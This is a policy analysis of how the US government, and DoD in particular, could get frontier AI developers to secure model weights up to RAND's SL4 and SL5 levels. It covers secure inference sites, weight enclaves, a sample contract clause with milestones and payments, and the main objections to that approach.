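RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers or agencies could build SL5 sites today for inference, the running of a finished model, using proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check critical components.

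Such a site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its conclusion rests on engineering analysis rather than experience with an operating site.

Training is harder to isolate because researchers constantly change the code and many of their experiments need direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would put systems that need such access into "weight enclaves" that run only tested and signed code. Researchers could not write and run code interactively there, though they could experiment more freely in the rest of the isolated network. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and transfers above the outbound cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge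 that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Chips are another constraint. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers' security models don't cover physical attacks. A developer has to request better protection while a chip is still being designed, years before the developer can install it. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to.

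The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed a two-to-three-year government effort toward SL5. It would start with small pilot sites for inference and then build full-scale facilities for "tens of billions" of dollars. That figure appears to cover whole facilities, so it probably overstates the extra cost of security, but the combined ceiling of DoD's four 2025 prototype agreements is only $800 million, or 4 percent of $20 billion, a low reading of IFP's figure.

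Data center operators spend far more than DoD does. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that they were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI. IAPS judges that these data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the outset. A requirement that arrives in 2027 could change the design of a data center still being planned, but by 2030 the developer might have to rebuild it.

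The burden SL4 would place on developers is less clear. Much of it would be lost research time, which depends on how a company works, and developers have little reason to publish their estimates.

### Published proposals for using federal purchasing

Mitch and colleagues offer the most developed plan. Under their "SecureAI Authorization," the White House budget office would issue a policy, the government would write it into the procurement rules, and GSA would run an AI extension of FedRAMP. A developer would determine its tier (High, Medium or Low), submit a security plan and pass an outside assessment. It would then scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents and undergo periodic audits. The government could suspend or revoke the authorization if the developer failed to meet the requirements.

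They present this as one option among several and worry that very strict requirements would drive developers away. Their separate plan for a security law includes stronger checks, such as in-person inspections, government penetration tests and protection for whistleblowers. A contract could also include the inspections and penetration tests if the developer agreed, so the purchasing model could be stronger than they describe.

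Thiergart and colleagues want developers, as buyers themselves, to write security features into their contracts with chip suppliers and to make those suppliers pass the requirements down to their subcontractors. They also suggest that classified government contracts could give developers access to better staff vetting. IFP leaves open whether the government should require, reward or merely encourage adoption of SL5.

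Section 1513 already requires DoD to write a strict tier of security requirements for the most capable AI. The published proposals supply technical measures and an administrative model for that tier, but no contract wording.

### A sample clause

DoD could negotiate a term like the following with each frontier developer. The dates and amounts of time are illustrative.

1. Assets. The developer and its parent company shall protect every copy, wherever stored, of the weights of any model used under this agreement, any model from which it derives (including by distillation), and any later model trained with at least as much computing power. Copies include checkpoints and compressed versions. The duty extends to every system that can read or change the weights.
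2. Attacker. By the dates below, the protections shall be likely to defeat a one-year operation by 100 skilled people with $10 million (SL4). For models that DoD designates in writing, the developer shall also prepare to resist 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion (SL5).
3. Milestones. The developer shall:
   - by June 30, 2027, report the number of copies and the number of people who can copy or alter them
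   - by December 31, 2027, meet SL3 and ensure that nobody can copy weights alone
   - by December 31, 2028, meet SL4, with hardware limits on data leaving weight stores and research systems, and confidential computing where suitable chips exist
   - by December 31, 2029, have a site that can bring a designated model to SL5 within six months of DoD's request.
4. Testing. The National Security Agency, or assessors whom DoD chooses, may attack any covered system twice a year, including with an employee's login. They shall try to remove a decoy file as large as the weights, and shall not remove the weights. The developer shall fix critical weaknesses within 30 days.
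5. Reports. The developer shall report any theft, tampering, unexplained copy or credible attempt within 72 hours of discovery. DoD shall keep the report confidential and shall not treat it, by itself, as proof of a breach of contract.
6. Payment. The developer shall pay for SL3. DoD shall pay for the tests, a fixed sum for each later milestone once assessors confirm it, and half the cost of the SL5 site. If the developer misses a milestone, DoD shall withhold the payment and, after 180 days, place no new orders.

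An annex would have to list the controls for each level, because RAND's levels are not a pass-or-fail test. DoD could build the annex from IL6 and the draft SL5 standard. Even with a good annex, a failed attempt to remove the decoy would be useful evidence of security but not proof, since a two-week test can't reproduce a year's work by 100 people.

### Would the clause work?

A contract term only works if it is in the developer's agreement, covers the asset, provides for checks and carries a sufficient penalty. To meet the first condition, DoD would have to negotiate the sample clause directly with each developer before buying its models, however it buys them.

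The clause covers weights well but training methods poorly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such methods. Because nobody can count how many copies of a method exist, methods would need a separate contract term covering staff, communications and access to code.

Government testers would give DoD much better evidence than a self-assessment. They would also learn how to break into a developer's most valuable systems, so the developer may reasonably ask for limits on who sees the results.

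The penalty is the hardest part. A developer that looks only at money complies when

q × (M + V) > C

where q is the chance that DoD discovers a failure, M is the milestone payment, V is the profit from other government business at stake, and C is the net cost of compliance. Suppose that SL4 costs a developer $300 million a year, that $100 million of other profit depends on compliance, and that testers would discover a failure nine times in ten. DoD would then have to pay more than

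($300 million ÷ 0.9) − $100 million = $233 million

That payment, for one year of security at one company, is above the ceiling of a 2025 prototype agreement. Paying four developers would cost over $900 million a year. The required payment falls quickly if developers want SL4 for their own reasons or if the SL4 measures slow research less than they fear. With C at $120 million, it would be only about $33 million.

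### The main objections

Developers may decline such contracts because defense revenue is small compared with their commercial sales. Milestone payments reduce that problem but don't remove it. Some people in the industry are interested in high security. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft SL5 standard, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. A security chief who already wants tighter controls could use a signed contract to win the budget for them.

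Strict isolation would slow research, and a developer that accepts it alone could fall behind. IFP gives this as one reason the market produces too little security. DoD could offer all frontier developers the same terms and make the most expensive milestones binding only once, say, three developers had signed. The signers would then face similar delays, but competitors abroad would not, which is a good reason to reserve the strictest isolation for models that would do serious harm in foreign hands.

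The fixed costs would also burden smaller developers most, so the clause should apply only above a training-compute threshold high enough to exclude most startups. A young company that crosses the threshold could rent space in a shared secure facility. IFP proposes government-owned sites that private partners would help operate, much as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

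The clause lets DoD use a model from the day of signing, while the developer improves its security over the next three years, though officials who want new models quickly might see it as another delay. Enforcing the clause would conflict with DoD's need for the model if a developer missed a milestone on one that commanders depended on. DoD would probably keep ordering, so the clause withholds money first.

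None of these adjustments helps with a developer that sells nothing to the government, and that developer may gain an advantage over competitors that sign contracts.

### Paying for security or helping with it

The government could instead give developers the security services they can't provide themselves. This help could reach developers that don't sell to the government, and they would have less reason to refuse it.

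Staff vetting is a good example. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's background questionnaire, limited to sources that companies can lawfully use. They doubt this would be enough against a determined state and list government involvement as an open question. IFP wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and DCSA to develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. It notes that this may require changes in employment law and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent.

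IFP also calls for faster clearances for key staff, regular intelligence on threats to AI systems, and quarterly test attacks on important systems by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. Those teams could use undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins that commercial testers can't match. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the National Security Agency extend its voluntary threat-detection partnerships to frontier developers and their data centers. It also recommends a small secure inference pilot to measure the cost of advanced security measures, which would give DoD better figures for milestone payments.

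Government help works best when a developer lacks knowledge or capability. A company will probably act on a warning that a foreign intelligence service is recruiting its engineers, but if it learns that its research cluster is vulnerable, it may still decide that isolating the cluster costs too much. Mitch and colleagues rate voluntary collaboration "low" for the security it would achieve, partly because developers would adopt it unevenly.

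Developers' own plans appear to have the same limit. When IFP published its proposal, Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties called only for SL2, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

Government payment can fill some of the gap, but the government could end up paying for protection that a developer would have bought anyway. The sample clause limits this by making the developer pay for everything up to SL3. DoD could also offer free vetting and threat intelligence to all developers but fund construction only for those that accept government testing.

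IFP suggests that government-built SL5 pilot sites could be used in an emergency to house models that are found to be dangerous after training. Moving a model there would protect it only if the developer also deleted the copies left behind or secured them equally well, so DoD should require this in the agreement before it pays for the building.
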